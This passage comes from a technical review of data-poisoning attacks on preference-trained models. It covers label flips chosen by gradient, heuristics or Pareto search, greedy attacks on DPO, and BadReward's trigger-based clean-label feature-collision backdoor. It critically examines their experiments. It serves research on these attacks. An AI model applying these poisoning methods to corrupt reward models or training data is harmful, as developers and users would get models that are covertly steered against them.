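The Hessian is the main computational burden. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with 10,000 parameters has a Hessian with 100 million entries. With 10 million parameters it has 100 trillion entries, which would take about 400 terabytes just to store at four bytes each. Some approximations, such as the conjugate gradient method, avoid storing the matrix, but when Wu and colleagues tried that method on reward models for Atari games, a single attack took about 12 hours. Wei and Zhang's method also needs a large batch of generated images to estimate the covariance well, which takes more memory. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so if a network can add a constant to every reward,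 its Hessian has no inverse unless something in training determines that constant.

### Two cheaper rules

Wei and Zhang also propose rules that need only the honest reward model. Each rule scores every pair and reverses the $\kappa n$ pairs with the highest scores. The gap rule uses $|R(x) - R(z)|$, on the reasoning that reversing a strong preference changes the learned reward most. The maximum rule uses the larger of $|R(x)|$ and $|R(z)|$, on the reasoning that a flip matters most when the pair includes a picture people strongly like or dislike.

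Take five pairs and a budget of two flips. The last two columns bear on how well the rules work.

| Rewards of the pair | Gap | Maximum | Maximum after subtracting 6 from every reward | Difference in honest weights $e^R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 9 | 10 | 5 | 22,024 |
| (10, 9) | 1 | 10 | 4 | 13,923 |
| (7, 3) | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1,077 |
| (5, 4) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 94 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

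The gap rule reverses (10, 1) and (7, 3). The maximum rule reverses (10, 1) and (10, 9).

Which rule does more harm depends on how the reward model generalises. If the model can learn only one number $\theta$ and scores every picture as $\theta$ times its honest reward, training on these five pairs gives $\theta = -0.27$ after the gap rule's flips and $\theta = -0.08$ after the maximum rule's flips. Both models then give higher scores to the pictures people like less, but the gap rule's reversal is more than three times as strong. If the model instead learns a separate score for each picture and separates the winner and loser of every pair by the same amount, reversing a pair changes the covariance in proportion to the difference in honest weights. By that measure, reversing (10, 9) has 13 times the effect of reversing (7, 3). Real reward models fall somewhere between these extremes, and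 the attacker can't tell where from the rules alone.

The rules also differ in how suspicious their flips look. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest user prefers a picture with reward 9 to one with reward 10 about 27 percent of the time, so flipping that pair is unremarkable. An honest user would choose 3 over 7 about once in 56 comparisons, and 1 over 10 about once in 8,100. The gap rule selects the flips that honest users would almost never make.

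The maximum rule has a basic weakness, because it depends on the level of the rewards, which comparisons don't determine. If every reward is 6 points lower, the rule reverses both the pair that was (10, 1) and the pair that was (2, 1), even though hardly anyone cares about the pictures in the second pair. The gap rule is unaffected because the gaps between rewards stay the same. When rewards run from 1 to 10, the maximum rule also cannot single out strongly disliked pictures, since their rewards have the smallest absolute values.

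Evidence from text models suggests that using rewards to choose which preference labels to reverse damages a model broadly. *SAFER* (2025) compares this method with one that chooses labels using the model's internal safety-related features, in both cases to corrupt the training data of reward models for chatbots. When the share of labels reversed by the reward-based method rose from 0.5 to 5 percent, one model's safety score fell from 89.9 to 77.7 and its score on ordinary chat fell from 88.8 to 57.5. The reward-based method therefore suits a rival who wants general misalignment, but not an attacker with a narrow target.

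### Looking for trade-offs

The last method treats harm and stealth as separate goals without fixing their relative importance in advance. Wei and Zhang generate $\kappa n$ random sets of flips, or 200 candidates for 1,000 pairs and $\kappa = 0.2$. For each candidate they record the covariance and the distance between $R$ and $\tilde R$. They then find the Pareto front, the candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Suppose three candidates have covariance and distance (−5, 3), (−4, 1) and (−3, 2). The second has both a lower covariance and a smaller distance than the third, so the front consists of the first two.

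For this they use NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that ranks candidates by how many others beat them, combines and mutates the better ones, and repeats. In their experiments they chose the candidate on the front with the lowest sum of the two measures, here (−4, 1). Using the sum is equivalent to setting $\alpha = 1$, so the method avoids weighting the measures during the search but still weights them when choosing the final candidate. The search needs no gradients through the training run, but every new candidate requires training another reward model. In Wei and Zhang's one-round comparison, the method lowered the average reward more than the others did, but it needed much more computation.

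### Promoting or demoting a chosen outcome

Wu and colleagues study a static problem, in which a developer trains a reward model on one stored dataset and no generator retrains on its own output. The attacker can reverse up to $B$ labels in the dataset to make the reward model rank a chosen outcome higher (promotion) or lower (demotion). Success in promotion is the probability that the chosen outcome's reward is at least as high as that of a randomly drawn one. This probability changes in jumps, so the gradient method instead maximises a smooth quantity, the chosen outcome's reward minus the average reward of a sample of outcomes. The attacker also doesn't know the random starting point from which the developer will train the network, so the method computes an attack for several random starting points and averages the resulting changes before choosing which labels to reverse. A version that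 relied on one pretrained network had almost no success in their simulated robot-control tasks.

Their alternative, which takes less computation, ranks pairs by their distance from a chosen outcome. To promote that outcome, the attacker reverses the pairs whose losers most resemble it, so that similar outcomes appear to win. To demote it, the attacker reverses the pairs whose winners most resemble it. Resemblance can be measured in the raw features, in a network's internal representation, or in the reward. These distance rules concentrate all the flips around one point, which is nearly the opposite of the gap rule, which selects pairs of very different pictures from anywhere in the data.

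Falsifying a few well-chosen preferences can be extremely effective. Wu and colleagues tested a hard case, promoting the outcome that the clean reward model scored lowest. For a reward model built on the language model LLaMA-7B, reversing 0.3 percent of the labels gave a 100 percent success rate, although they could run this test only once. They attribute the result largely to the dataset, which covers a limited set of prompts and responses, so many pairs contain near copies of the promoted one. The 0.3 percent figure is therefore probably a poor guide to image generators, where users choose among new pictures each time. Reversing 10 percent of the labels gave about 90 percent success in one simulated robot-control task and just over 50 percent in two others. The best method also varied, with gradients working best in robot control as the budget grew and distance rules clearly working best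 on product reviews with a neural-network reward model.

### Flipping labels against DPO

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that the effect of flipping each preference is easy to calculate for a simple class of models trained with DPO. In these log-linear models, each possible output has a fixed list of features, and its log-probability is a weighted sum of them, up to a normalising constant. Training adjusts only the weights.

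In the earlier reward-model example, a true label pulled with strength 0.27 and a false one pulled the opposite way with strength 0.73. These two strengths always add to 1, so reversing a label changes the pull by the same amount whatever scores the network currently assigns. In a log-linear model, the flip thus adds a fixed vector $v_i$ to the gradient, equal to $\beta$ times the difference between the winner's features and the loser's. The attacker can calculate all these vectors once, which removes the inner level of the problem.

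Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the honest loss at the model the attacker wants training to produce. The flips succeed exactly when their vectors add up to $-g^\dagger$. Finding such a set is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods. One rewrites the problem as a search for a nearby point in a high-dimensional lattice, with a penalty for using any flip more than once. The other, Binary Matching Pursuit Attack, is a greedy method that repeatedly chooses the flip whose vector lines up best with the remaining target and subtracts that vector, until it reaches the limit on flips or the remainder is small enough.

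The greedy rule measures alignment by absolute value, although a flip can push in only one direction. The rule can therefore select a vector that has the same length as the remaining target but points in exactly the opposite direction, which doubles the remainder. Yang and colleagues prove that the rule selects correct flips when the vectors point in sufficiently different directions and few flips are needed, so this error can occur only when those conditions aren't met.

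Their analysis also gives limits that hold for any algorithm. Since each vector has a length of at most $2\beta$, the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips to reach the target exactly. A finer condition uses $\mu$, the largest similarity between the directions of any two vectors. If no vector is longer than 1, no set of $K$ flips can reach the target when $\|g^\dagger\|^2 > K + \mu K(K-1)$. With ten flips and $\mu = 0.2$, a target gradient longer than about 5.3 cannot be reached. If all the vectors pointed the same way, the limit would be 10. A dataset with many similar comparisons therefore lets an attacker shift the gradient further with the same number of flips, which fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of their 0.3 percent result.

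Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of text responses. They chose seven comparisons to flip and set the target to whatever those flips would produce. Both methods recovered all seven flips, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy one in 0.14 milliseconds. Measured by total difference between probabilities, the retrained model ended about 0.012 from the target and about 0.224 from the honestly trained model. The test shows that the algorithms can find a solution when one exists, but there may be no set of flips that produces the target a real attacker wants. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which uses the greedy method to test defences, therefore also considers targets part of the way between the reference model and the full target.

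The fixed vectors do not apply to Diffusion-DPO, because it trains a neural network whose behaviour is not linear in its parameters. Yang and colleagues also derive an exact shift for general models, but it changes with the parameters, so someone attacking an image generator would again have to track the parameters throughout training.

### What the rival has to know

Wei and Zhang assume that the rival's customers and the target's users have the same distribution of preferences. If the distributions differ, the rival can help the target by mistake. In the earlier two-picture example with very large menus, honest users alone raise A's share from 50 to 67 percent in one round. Now suppose the rival's customers prefer B, so the rival tells its recruits to favour A by ten to one. If the recruits make 20 percent of the selections, A's share rises to 72 percent, and the target's users, who prefer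 A, are better off. People choose platforms partly because they like the pictures, so the two platforms' users seem likely to differ somewhat in taste.

The role of $\kappa$ is less clear than the formula suggests. Wei and Zhang describe it as the rate at which falsified choices succeed on the target platform, since some recruits may fail and some picks may never reach the training data. But in the optimisation, $\kappa$ limits how many of its own stored labels the rival may reverse. If the rival plans for 200 reversals and only half of the corresponding choices get through, it has optimised the wrong attack. Wei and Zhang acknowledge that a real attacker may not know the success rate.

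Recruits who could choose freely would do the most harm in a single round by picking the least-liked picture on every menu, which requires none of these calculations. Selecting flips carefully matters when a limited number of false labels has to sway a reward model trained mostly on honest ones, as in the experiments. Wei and Zhang train $\tilde R$ on pairs that include the flips and then use $\tilde R$ to select all the images for retraining, so the flips corrupt the curator itself and there is no separate share $\phi$ of malicious pickers.

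In that setting, the attacker needs influence over the target's own pairs, which depends on who labels them. Wu and colleagues mention a public dataset of about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, four of whom could falsify nearly 6 percent of the pairs. However, four annotators can falsify only the pairs they receive, while the algorithms choose from all the pairs. When Wu and colleagues let the attacker see and alter only part of the data, the success rate fell relatively slowly.

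Recruits on a live platform also have to add choices, because they cannot reverse those that others have made. In the earlier example, A won 73 of 100 comparisons. Reversing ten of those wins lowers A's win rate to 63 percent, but reaching the same rate by adding false votes for B takes about 16 votes. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses attackers who add pairs to impose a chosen model. According to Yang and colleagues, it shows that the number of added pairs has to grow in proportion to the original dataset.

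The rival's stored pairs also won't reappear on the target platform, where recruits see sets of newly generated images. A list of flips is useful only if it can be turned into a rule for judging new images, so the attack depends on how well $\tilde R$ generalises. *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (2024) avoids this problem with ranking attacks that fabricate comparisons as data arrives, without knowledge of later data or the true distribution. It criticises earlier methods as impractical because they assume the attacker has an ideal opportunity and too much power.

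Studies of text models disagree about how much of an attack's effect carries over from the reward model to the model trained with it. *RLHFPoison* (2023) lists as a limitation that its label flips affect only the reward model and not the later reinforcement learning, which makes the attack less effective. Wu and colleagues found a much smaller drop in effectiveness. A language model trained with their corrupted reward model chose the promoted response 93 percent of the time with 1 percent of labels reversed and 99 percent of the time with 5 percent reversed, compared with less than 1 percent without an attack. But the promoted response was the same text throughout. In a self-consuming loop, the false preference would have to carry over to images generated after the rival's customers voted.

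## Falsified preferences tested on retrained image models

Wei and Zhang tested their attacks on small image generators, using a formula in place of real users. The main experiments use a diffusion model and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 very small photographs in ten equal classes numbered from 0 (airplane) to 9 (truck). In each round, the generator produces 50,000 images, a reward model selects 25,000 of them, and the next generator trains on those. The main runs last ten rounds.

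The simulated users prefer low-numbered classes. A separate image classifier, with 92.79 percent accuracy on test photographs, assigns each picture a class. The picture's reward is 10 minus the class number, so airplanes get 10 and trucks get 1. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, such a user prefers an airplane to an automobile 73 percent of the time and to a truck almost always. Wei and Zhang repeat the test on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with a reward of 100 minus the class number and a classifier with 72.63 percent accuracy.

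This simulated taste is easy to measure, but it differs from real taste because it concerns the subject of the picture, which users of commercial generators specify in the prompt. It is also easy to learn. On CIFAR-10, the classifier that defines the reward is a VGG11 network, and the reward models extract image features with a pretrained VGG11, so they start with features that already separate the classes. Human taste is much harder to predict, and a reward model that learned it poorly might respond differently to false labels.

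The paper describes the honest labels in two ways. In the main text, they follow the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the less-liked picture would win about 9 percent of comparisons between different classes if the classes were equally common. In the printed algorithm, the picture with the higher reward always wins. If the code follows the algorithm, every false label comes from the attack.

### Ten rounds of retraining

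With unaltered labels, the average reward on CIFAR-10 rose steadily and airplanes made up a growing share of the output. When Wei and Zhang used the gradient method to select 20 percent of the labels and reversed them, the average fell steadily, and the generator ended up drawing mainly horses, ships and trucks, the three classes users like least. (The paper's text calls class 9 "frog", but its class list shows that it is truck.) When they reversed a random 20 percent, the average rose slightly and then fluctuated, and the generator still drew a reasonable number of airplanes and automobiles. The individual pictures stayed recognisable.

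"Mainly" probably means a modest majority. Wei and Zhang plot the average reward on a scale that starts at 4, so it apparently never fell lower. The average reward is 2 for horses, ships and trucks and 7 for the other seven classes. If the classes within each group were equally common, an overall average of 4 would mean that the three least-liked classes made up 60 percent of the output, compared with 30 percent of the original photographs.

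The loop with honest feedback also moved more slowly than the theory predicts. If users picked one image from each pair and every new generator reproduced its training set exactly, airplanes would go from 10 percent of the output to 18, 30, 46 and 62 percent in four rounds. The plots of class shares only go up to 60 percent, so airplanes seem not to have passed that level in ten rounds. The retrained generators probably reproduced only part of each shift in the data. The theory is therefore a poor guide to how many rounds an attack needs in practice.

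The results of the random attack varied widely between runs. Wei and Zhang report two further runs with the same settings. In one, the average reward kept increasing in the later rounds, so the generator ended up better aligned with users, while in the other it declined gradually throughout. This spread is larger than one might expect. If honest labels are always right, reversing a random fifth of them still leaves the better-liked class winning 80 percent of its comparisons, so a reward model trained on enough pairs would rank the classes as before. The steady decline suggests that there were few pairs or that the reward model was noisy, but the paper does not give the number of pairs.

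The paper shows only one ten-round gradient run on CIFAR-10, and given this spread, a single run whose reward falls can't be told apart from an unlucky random one. The CIFAR-100 experiment makes luck a less likely explanation, because honest curation again raised the average reward and gradient-chosen flips again lowered it, with the output shifting towards classes 60 to 99. But CIFAR-100 has no random run for comparison.

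On CIFAR-100, the attack also lowered the average reward much less than honest curation raised it. Equal class shares would give an average of 50.5, and the plotted scale runs from 45 to 85, so the attack seems to have lowered the average by at most 5.5 points from the equal-share level, while honest curation raised it by about 30. Most of the difference between the two generators after ten rounds comes from improvement that the attack prevented.

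Wei and Zhang describe the CIFAR-10 curves as consistent with their Lemma 3.3, but the lemma concerns the average of $e^{r}$ and the curves show the average of $r$. With these rewards, one average can rise while the other falls. Equal class shares give an average $r$ of 5.5 and an average $e^{r}$ of about 3,480. A generator that draws 20 percent airplanes and 80 percent trucks has an average $r$ of only 2.8 but an average $e^{r}$ of about 4,410, because $e^{r}$ for an airplane is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The curves do show that typical outputs became less popular, which is what a rival company would care about.

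### One round, method by method

To compare the methods directly, Wei and Zhang applied each one to the same CIFAR-10 data, reversed 20 percent of the pairs, and measured the average reward after a single round. The average reward is 5.5 when all classes have equal shares. The last column shows how much of the honest gain over 5.5 each attack removed.

| How the labels were chosen | Average reward after one round | Share of the honest gain removed |
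|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 6.36 | – |
| Gradient, attacker's and target's reward models differ in design | 5.65 | 83% |
| Gradient, same design | 5.60 | 89% |
| Largest reward gap | 5.60 | 89% |
| Largest absolute reward | 5.56 | 93% |
| Pareto search | 5.47 | 103% |

One round of attack roughly cancels one round of honest curation but does not produce a generator that favours what users dislike, since all five averages lie within 0.15 of 5.5. The reversal in the ten-round runs comes from repetition. The 5.5 is only a reference point, because Wei and Zhang don't state the original generator's average. If the gradient attack lowered the reward from the first round, the original average must have been slightly above 5.5.

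A simple calculation shows why 20 percent is enough to cancel curation here. It assumes that the classes are equally common, the honest labels contain no mistakes, and the reward model learns one score per class. The gap rule reverses the preference in every pair whose classes are at least six places apart, such as airplane and frog or cat and truck, and these make up exactly 20 percent of random pairs. Airplanes now beat only the five classes just below them, and trucks, which used to lose to everything, beat airplanes, automobiles, birds and cats. Each of the first five classes wins against five of its nine rivals, and each of the last five wins against four. The fitted scores put the first five classes only 0.4 points above the last five, so the reward model scores all the classes almost equally. Picking one image from each pair according to these scores gives an average reward of 5.75,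 compared with 7.03 when honest users pick.

The rule based on the largest absolute reward, by contrast, would spend nearly all its budget on pairs that include an airplane, which make up 19 percent of the total, if the learned scores resemble the true ones. Airplanes would then drop to the bottom of the ranking and automobiles would move to the top. This fits Wei and Zhang's observation that a heuristic attack left an unusually high share of automobiles, which they attribute to the heuristics being "not sufficiently global". But it can't be the whole explanation, because with automobiles at the top and the other classes in their honest order, picking the better-ranked image from each pair would give an average of about 6.25, well above the reported 5.56. The learned scores may have had a different zero point, which would change the pairs this rule selects.

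The paper's average rewards do not support its claim that the heuristics performed worse than the gradient methods. A lower average means a stronger attack, and the rule based on the largest absolute reward reached a lower average than either gradient version. The gap rule beat the gradient attack that used a different reward model and was 0.002 behind the one that used the same design. Only the Pareto search had a clearly different average.

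The paper gives no error bars and does not mention repeated runs for this comparison, so even the Pareto search's lead is uncertain. If each average comes from 50,000 images, the sampling error is about 0.013, which is smaller than most of the gaps in the table. But this figure leaves out the variation between training runs, which could be considerable given how far the random attacks diverged. The comparison also omits random flips, so it does not show how much of the one-round effect depends on choosing the labels carefully. The data support the claim that all five methods did serious damage in one round, but not a ranking of the other four methods.

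Changing the design of the reward model made little difference to the attack. In one gradient test, the target's and attacker's models both had a single layer on top of the VGG11 features. In the other, their layers differed, and the attack still removed 83 percent of the honest gain. This is mildly worrying for a company that relies on keeping its reward model secret. However, both designs use the same type of feature extractor, and a company whose model represents images differently might be harder to attack.

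### What the 20 percent refers to

The 20 percent in these experiments is the flip budget $\kappa$, which is a share of labels. The theory's malicious share $\phi$ is a share of selections, and it equals 1 here because the corrupted reward model selects all 25,000 images.

Suppose that honest users made 80 percent of the selections from pairs of images, and that the other 20 percent came from users who always pick the less-liked class. An honest user chooses an airplane over an automobile 73 percent of the time, so the airplane would still win $0.8 \times 0.73$, or 58 percent, of these pairs. Every other pairing of classes favours the better-liked one at least as much. The average reward after one round would be about 6.4 instead of 7.0, and with repetition the output would still converge on airplanes. A 20 percent malicious share in a loop of this kind therefore could not cause the reversal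 that Wei and Zhang observed.

If users with exactly the opposite taste lower the average as much as honest users raise it, the one-round drop from 6.36 to between 5.65 and 5.47 is roughly equivalent to a malicious share of 42 to 52 percent. By this estimate, a false label passed through a reward model had more than twice the effect of a false selection. The reward model spreads the influence of a false label to every image that resembles the labeled pair, while a false selection affects only one place in the training set.

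How far the results apply to a real company depends on how it uses its feedback. Wei and Zhang's experiments resemble a company that trains a reward model on users' choices and uses it to filter images. Their motivating scenario, in which recruits select pictures on a rival's platform, involves a company that instead retrains directly on the pictures its users enlarged. That setup is closer to the theory, and an attacker there would need a much larger share of the users.

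### Eight clusters of points

Wei and Zhang also ran a simpler test on points in the plane. The real data form eight tight clusters, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2. A reward model selects 5,000 of 10,000 generated points per round, and the plots cover five rounds. The reward is zero up to a distance of 3 from the cluster at (2, 0) and then increases by 10 for each further unit. The opposite cluster has reward 10, its two neighbours have about 7, and the other five have zero.

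The attacks reverse 20 or 50 percent of the labels. Wei and Zhang call the 50 percent version severe, and it is close to the worst possible case. When the clusters are equally common, users like both points equally or almost equally in 47 percent of random pairs, so they have a real preference in only 53 percent. An attacker who can reverse half of all labels can therefore reverse about 94 percent of the labels on pairs with a real preference, compared with 38 percent for an attacker who can reverse 20 percent of all labels. The results appear only as scatter plots, without average rewards or cluster shares, so the test illustrates the drift but adds little evidence on its size.

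### Adding real photographs

Wei and Zhang tested whether real data protects a generator by mixing CIFAR-10 photographs with images selected under the gradient attack, at real-to-corrupted ratios of 4:1, 1:1 and 1:4. The real photographs pulled the class shares back towards those of the original dataset, but none of the mixtures made the generator favour airplanes as honest users would. They found the same with the eight clusters after the 50 percent attack. They conclude that adding a limited amount of real data does not defend against the attack.

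The test does not compare the attack with honest curation using the same amount of real data, so it cannot show how much harm the attack did. At a 4:1 ratio of real to selected images, real photographs alone contribute $0.8 \times 5.5 = 4.4$ to the average reward of each training set. The selected images contribute between 0.2 and 2, so the average must lie between 4.6 and 6.4 whichever images users select. Honest users could not have moved the generator far from equal class shares either, so the fact that the output stayed near the real data at this ratio is weak evidence about the attack's effect.

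At 1:4, where only a fifth of each training set is real, honest choices and an attack both have more room to move the average, which can range from 1.9 to 9.1. A company that mixes in real data has to choose between these situations. The experiment supports the modest claim that more real data brings the output closer to the real distribution. For menus of two, Zhao and colleagues' stability theorem requires more than half of the training data to be real, so it covers only the 4:1 mixture.

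### Follow-up work

No other group seems to have published a replication of these experiments as of October 2026. The closest later work, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, comes from the same group at Ohio State University. It summarises the 2025 finding on real data as "improves robustness", which is more favourable than the original paper's description. Its own CIFAR-10 experiments instead concern users whose taste drifts towards what the generator shows them.

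Drifting taste could make an attack harder to undo. If users' preferences are fixed, honest choices pull the generator back once the recruits leave, as long as the output still includes pictures people like. If users come to like what they see, the recovery may never start. The 2026 paper proves that, without real data, an image locks in permanently when it already dominates the output and users' taste is close to it. The proof requires the image to make up more than 75 percent of the output, and in the CIFAR-10 runs no class seems to have passed 60 percent, though lock-in might also happen below the 75 percent level. With enough real data in every round, the loop settles at the same point wherever it starts, so the effects of a temporary attack would fade.

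Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two generators that train partly on each other's output. They find that, unlike in a single isolated loop, increasing honest curation of one model can reduce either model's alignment with users. A company running one of these models could therefore see user satisfaction fall after adding honest feedback, just as it would under attack. Wei and Zhang's 2025 experiments use one generator and one fixed taste, so they leave out this source of confusion.

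## Poisoned image pairs that honest annotators approve

Wei and Zhang's rival reversed a fifth of the labels to make a generator's images go against its users' preferences in general. BadReward only tries to add a target concept to images whose prompts contain a trigger, and it needs far fewer poisoned pairs. Duan and colleagues assume that the attacker can contribute pairs to the developer's preference data and knows which encoder the reward model uses. The attacker does not need access to the generator or its training program.

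The first version of the paper, from June 2025, tested the attack on two older generators, Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SD Turbo. The 2026 version uses SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The results below come from the 2026 version unless noted otherwise, but the 2025 version includes side experiments that help explain how the attack behaves.

### When the attacker sets the labels

In the simplest case, the attacker supplies both the pictures and the label, as a dishonest labelling contractor could. Suppose the trigger is "old" and the target concept is eyeglasses. A poisoned pair might have the prompt "an old man reading in a park", a preferred picture in which the man wears glasses, and a rejected one in which he doesn't. Because the prompt doesn't include glasses, the label trains the reward model to score pictures with glasses higher when the prompt mentions somebody old.

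The attacker gains a lot from choosing both pictures, because they can make the target concept the main difference between them. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that the pictures in an ordinary preference pair often differ in style, flaws and accuracy at once, so a reward model can predict many labels from general attractiveness rather than from what the picture shows.

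Honest annotators are an obstacle to this version of the attack. Before poisoning, the reward model's preference for blood in "traffic accident" pictures was 0.258 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 0.5 means indifference, the model had learned from honest data to score blood lower. Annotators with the same preference would reject the bloody picture in about three pairs out of four, and each of those labels would work against the attack. The attacker could pair the bloody picture with a much uglier one so that annotators would choose it, but anyone who later looked through the data would still see the blood.

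### Fooling the encoder

The clean-label version hides the target concept from annotators. They compare a good ordinary picture, slightly altered, with a visibly worse one, and correctly prefer the good one. The attacker alters the good picture's pixels so that its encoder representation is close to that of a third picture. This third picture is for the same prompt and shows the target concept, but annotators never see it.

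This is a feature collision. If $f$ is the encoder, $x$ the ordinary picture and $x_c$ the picture with the target concept, the attacker looks for an altered picture $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \|f(x')-f(x_c)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

The first part measures how far apart the two pictures are in the encoder's representation. The constraint limits how much each pixel value may change. These values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8 would let each one move by at most 8 steps.

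The idea comes from research on image classifiers. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) minimised the same distance plus $\beta\|x'-x\|^2$, a penalty on the total change to the picture. A larger $\beta$ keeps the altered picture closer to the original. They could, for example, alter a photograph of a dog so that an expert would still correctly label it "dog" but the network represented it like one particular photograph of a fish. After training on the altered photograph, the classifier labelled the fish a dog.

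Changes too small to notice can move a picture far in an encoder's output because their effects add up across many pixel values. Take a simplified encoder whose single output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights that all have the same size $a$ but different signs. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. If each value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically changes by about $\varepsilon a$ times 388, the square root of 150,528. If each value instead moves in the direction that raises the output, the change is $\varepsilon a$ times 150,528, or 388 times the typical effect of random noise of the same strength. Real encoders are not linear and have many outputs, but a picture has enough pixel values to allow for both. The CLIP encoder in the 2025 version describes a picture with 768 numbers,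 so the attacker can adjust 196 pixel values for each number that has to match.

In this simplified encoder, the shift grows in proportion to the limit $\varepsilon$. Raising the limit brings the altered picture closer to the target until the match is complete. Raising it further only makes the picture look stranger. Shafahi and colleagues found that a limit of 2 out of 255 was enough for their attack to succeed every time on a network that separated dogs from fish.

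### Why it matters that the encoder stays fixed

Many reward models score a picture $x$ as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is a large pretrained encoder and $g$ is a small network called the head. Suppose the developer freezes the encoder and trains only the head. If $f(x')$ equals $f(x_c)$ exactly, every possible $g$ gives the two pictures the same score, so training cannot reward the altered picture $x'$ without equally rewarding $x_c$, the picture with the concept. If the match is only close, a head could in principle separate the two, but training doesn't push it to do so because the picture with the concept never appears in the data.

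Shafahi and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a pretrained network, added one altered picture to 1,800 honest ones and trained the last layer to separate dogs from fish. They repeated this 1,099 times with different targets, and the classifier mislabelled the target every time. Its overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5 percent. When they trained all the layers of a different, smaller network, a single altered picture no longer worked, because the early layers learned to represent it like the pictures it resembled. They then needed about 50 altered pictures, each with a faint overlay of the target, to succeed up to 60 percent of the time.

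The perfect score is partly due to the setting. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit any poisoned example exactly, and Shafahi and colleagues say that a perfect score isn't generally possible. BadReward (2025) also had more trainable weights than examples. Duan and colleagues froze the CLIP encoder and trained a head of about 1.7 million weights on 13,000 honest pairs and the poisoned ones.

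Other reward models freeze less. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *ImageReward* on the BLIP encoder and found that it overfitted quickly unless they froze some of the layers. It is one of the two designs that Duan and colleagues attack in the 2026 version. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) retrains the last 20 layers of CLIP's image encoder, and *Pick-a-Pic* also fine-tunes CLIP for its reward model. *DiT-Reward* (2026) uses the main network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to read the picture and freezes only the surrounding components that compress the picture and encode the text.

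An attacker can still exploit partial freezing by making the two pictures match at the output of the last frozen layer. Every later layer then receives nearly the same input for both pictures, however the developer trains it. This is probably harder, since early layers keep more of the visible detail. Full fine-tuning leaves no frozen layer to target, and it can change the representation a lot. HPSv3 is a recent reward model that its developers fine-tuned from a vision-language model. Su and colleagues report that the fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at predicting human preferences by 10.2 points and lowered its score by 16.6 points on Winoground, a test in which the same words describe different scenes. Pictures that matched in the original network might no longer match after a change that large. But fine-tuning with a low learning rate may leave most collisions intact, and Shafahi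 and colleagues' result for fully trained networks concerns a small classifier, not a reward model.

### What 2 percent of the pairs does to the reward model

Duan and colleagues tested six combinations of trigger and target concept with 2 percent of the preference pairs poisoned. With "traffic accident" as the trigger and blood as the target, the reward model's preference for blood rose from 0.258 to 0.976, so it went from penalizing blood to strongly rewarding it.

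Poisoned pairs can outnumber honest ones on a particular subject because most honest pairs concern other things. Suppose a collection has 44,900 honest comparisons, as Duan and colleagues' did, and one in a thousand is about a traffic accident. There would be about 45 honest pairs on that subject and about 900 poisoned ones. Suppose all 45 compare a picture with blood to one without, and blood wins 25.8 percent of them. If the attacker sets the labels so that blood wins every poisoned pair, its overall win rate becomes 96 percent. A reward model that reproduced the win rates for this kind of prompt would come close to the measured value.

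The same 900 pairs would have little effect on a common subject. If a fifth of the honest comparisons involved the target concept, and it won 25.8 percent of them, the poisoned pairs would raise its win rate only to 33 percent. The overall percentage of poisoned pairs is therefore a poor measure of an attack with a trigger. The number of honest pairs on the same subject matters more, so a trigger that people seldom mention gives the attacker an advantage.

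The 2025 version varied the proportion of poisoned pairs from 1 to 3 percent and the length of the reinforcement learning from 200 to 800 steps, on Stable Diffusion v1.4. More poisoned pairs and more steps generally put the concept into more pictures. With 3 percent, the share of pictures with the concept levelled off between 400 and 800 steps. But some runs with 1 percent produced the concept more often than runs with 2 or 3 percent, which Duan and colleagues attributed to the match between the attacker's pictures and the reward model, and to chance in reinforcement learning. They gave no error bars, so the experiment doesn't show how much raising the proportion above 1 percent strengthened the attack.

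### Reinforcement learning repeats the bias

During reinforcement learning, the reward model is fixed and no person looks at the pictures it scores. The attack no longer depends on altered pixels. Whenever the generator draws an accident with blood, the encoder represents it near the pictures that won the poisoned comparisons, so it gets a high score. The update then makes such pictures more likely, and the next batch contains more of them. According to Duan and colleagues, this repetition amplifies the corruption.

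Part of the amplification comes from how Flow-GRPO calculates each picture's advantage: it subtracts the group's average score from the picture's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, show that because reward models often give almost the same score to all pictures for one prompt, dividing by the very small standard deviation turns a negligible difference into a large advantage. They call this an illusory advantage and report that it also magnifies small biases in the reward model. In their tests, without any attack, training with one reward model led to oversaturated pictures and training with another led to unnaturally dark ones. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes the same tight clustering of scores for CLIP and for version 2.1 of the Human Preference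 Score.

A poisoned preference benefits from this directly. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the pictures in a group contain the target concept, that the poisoned reward model gives them $\delta$ extra points, and that the scores are otherwise equal. The mean is then $q\delta$ above the ordinary score and the standard deviation is $\delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the advantage of a picture with the concept is

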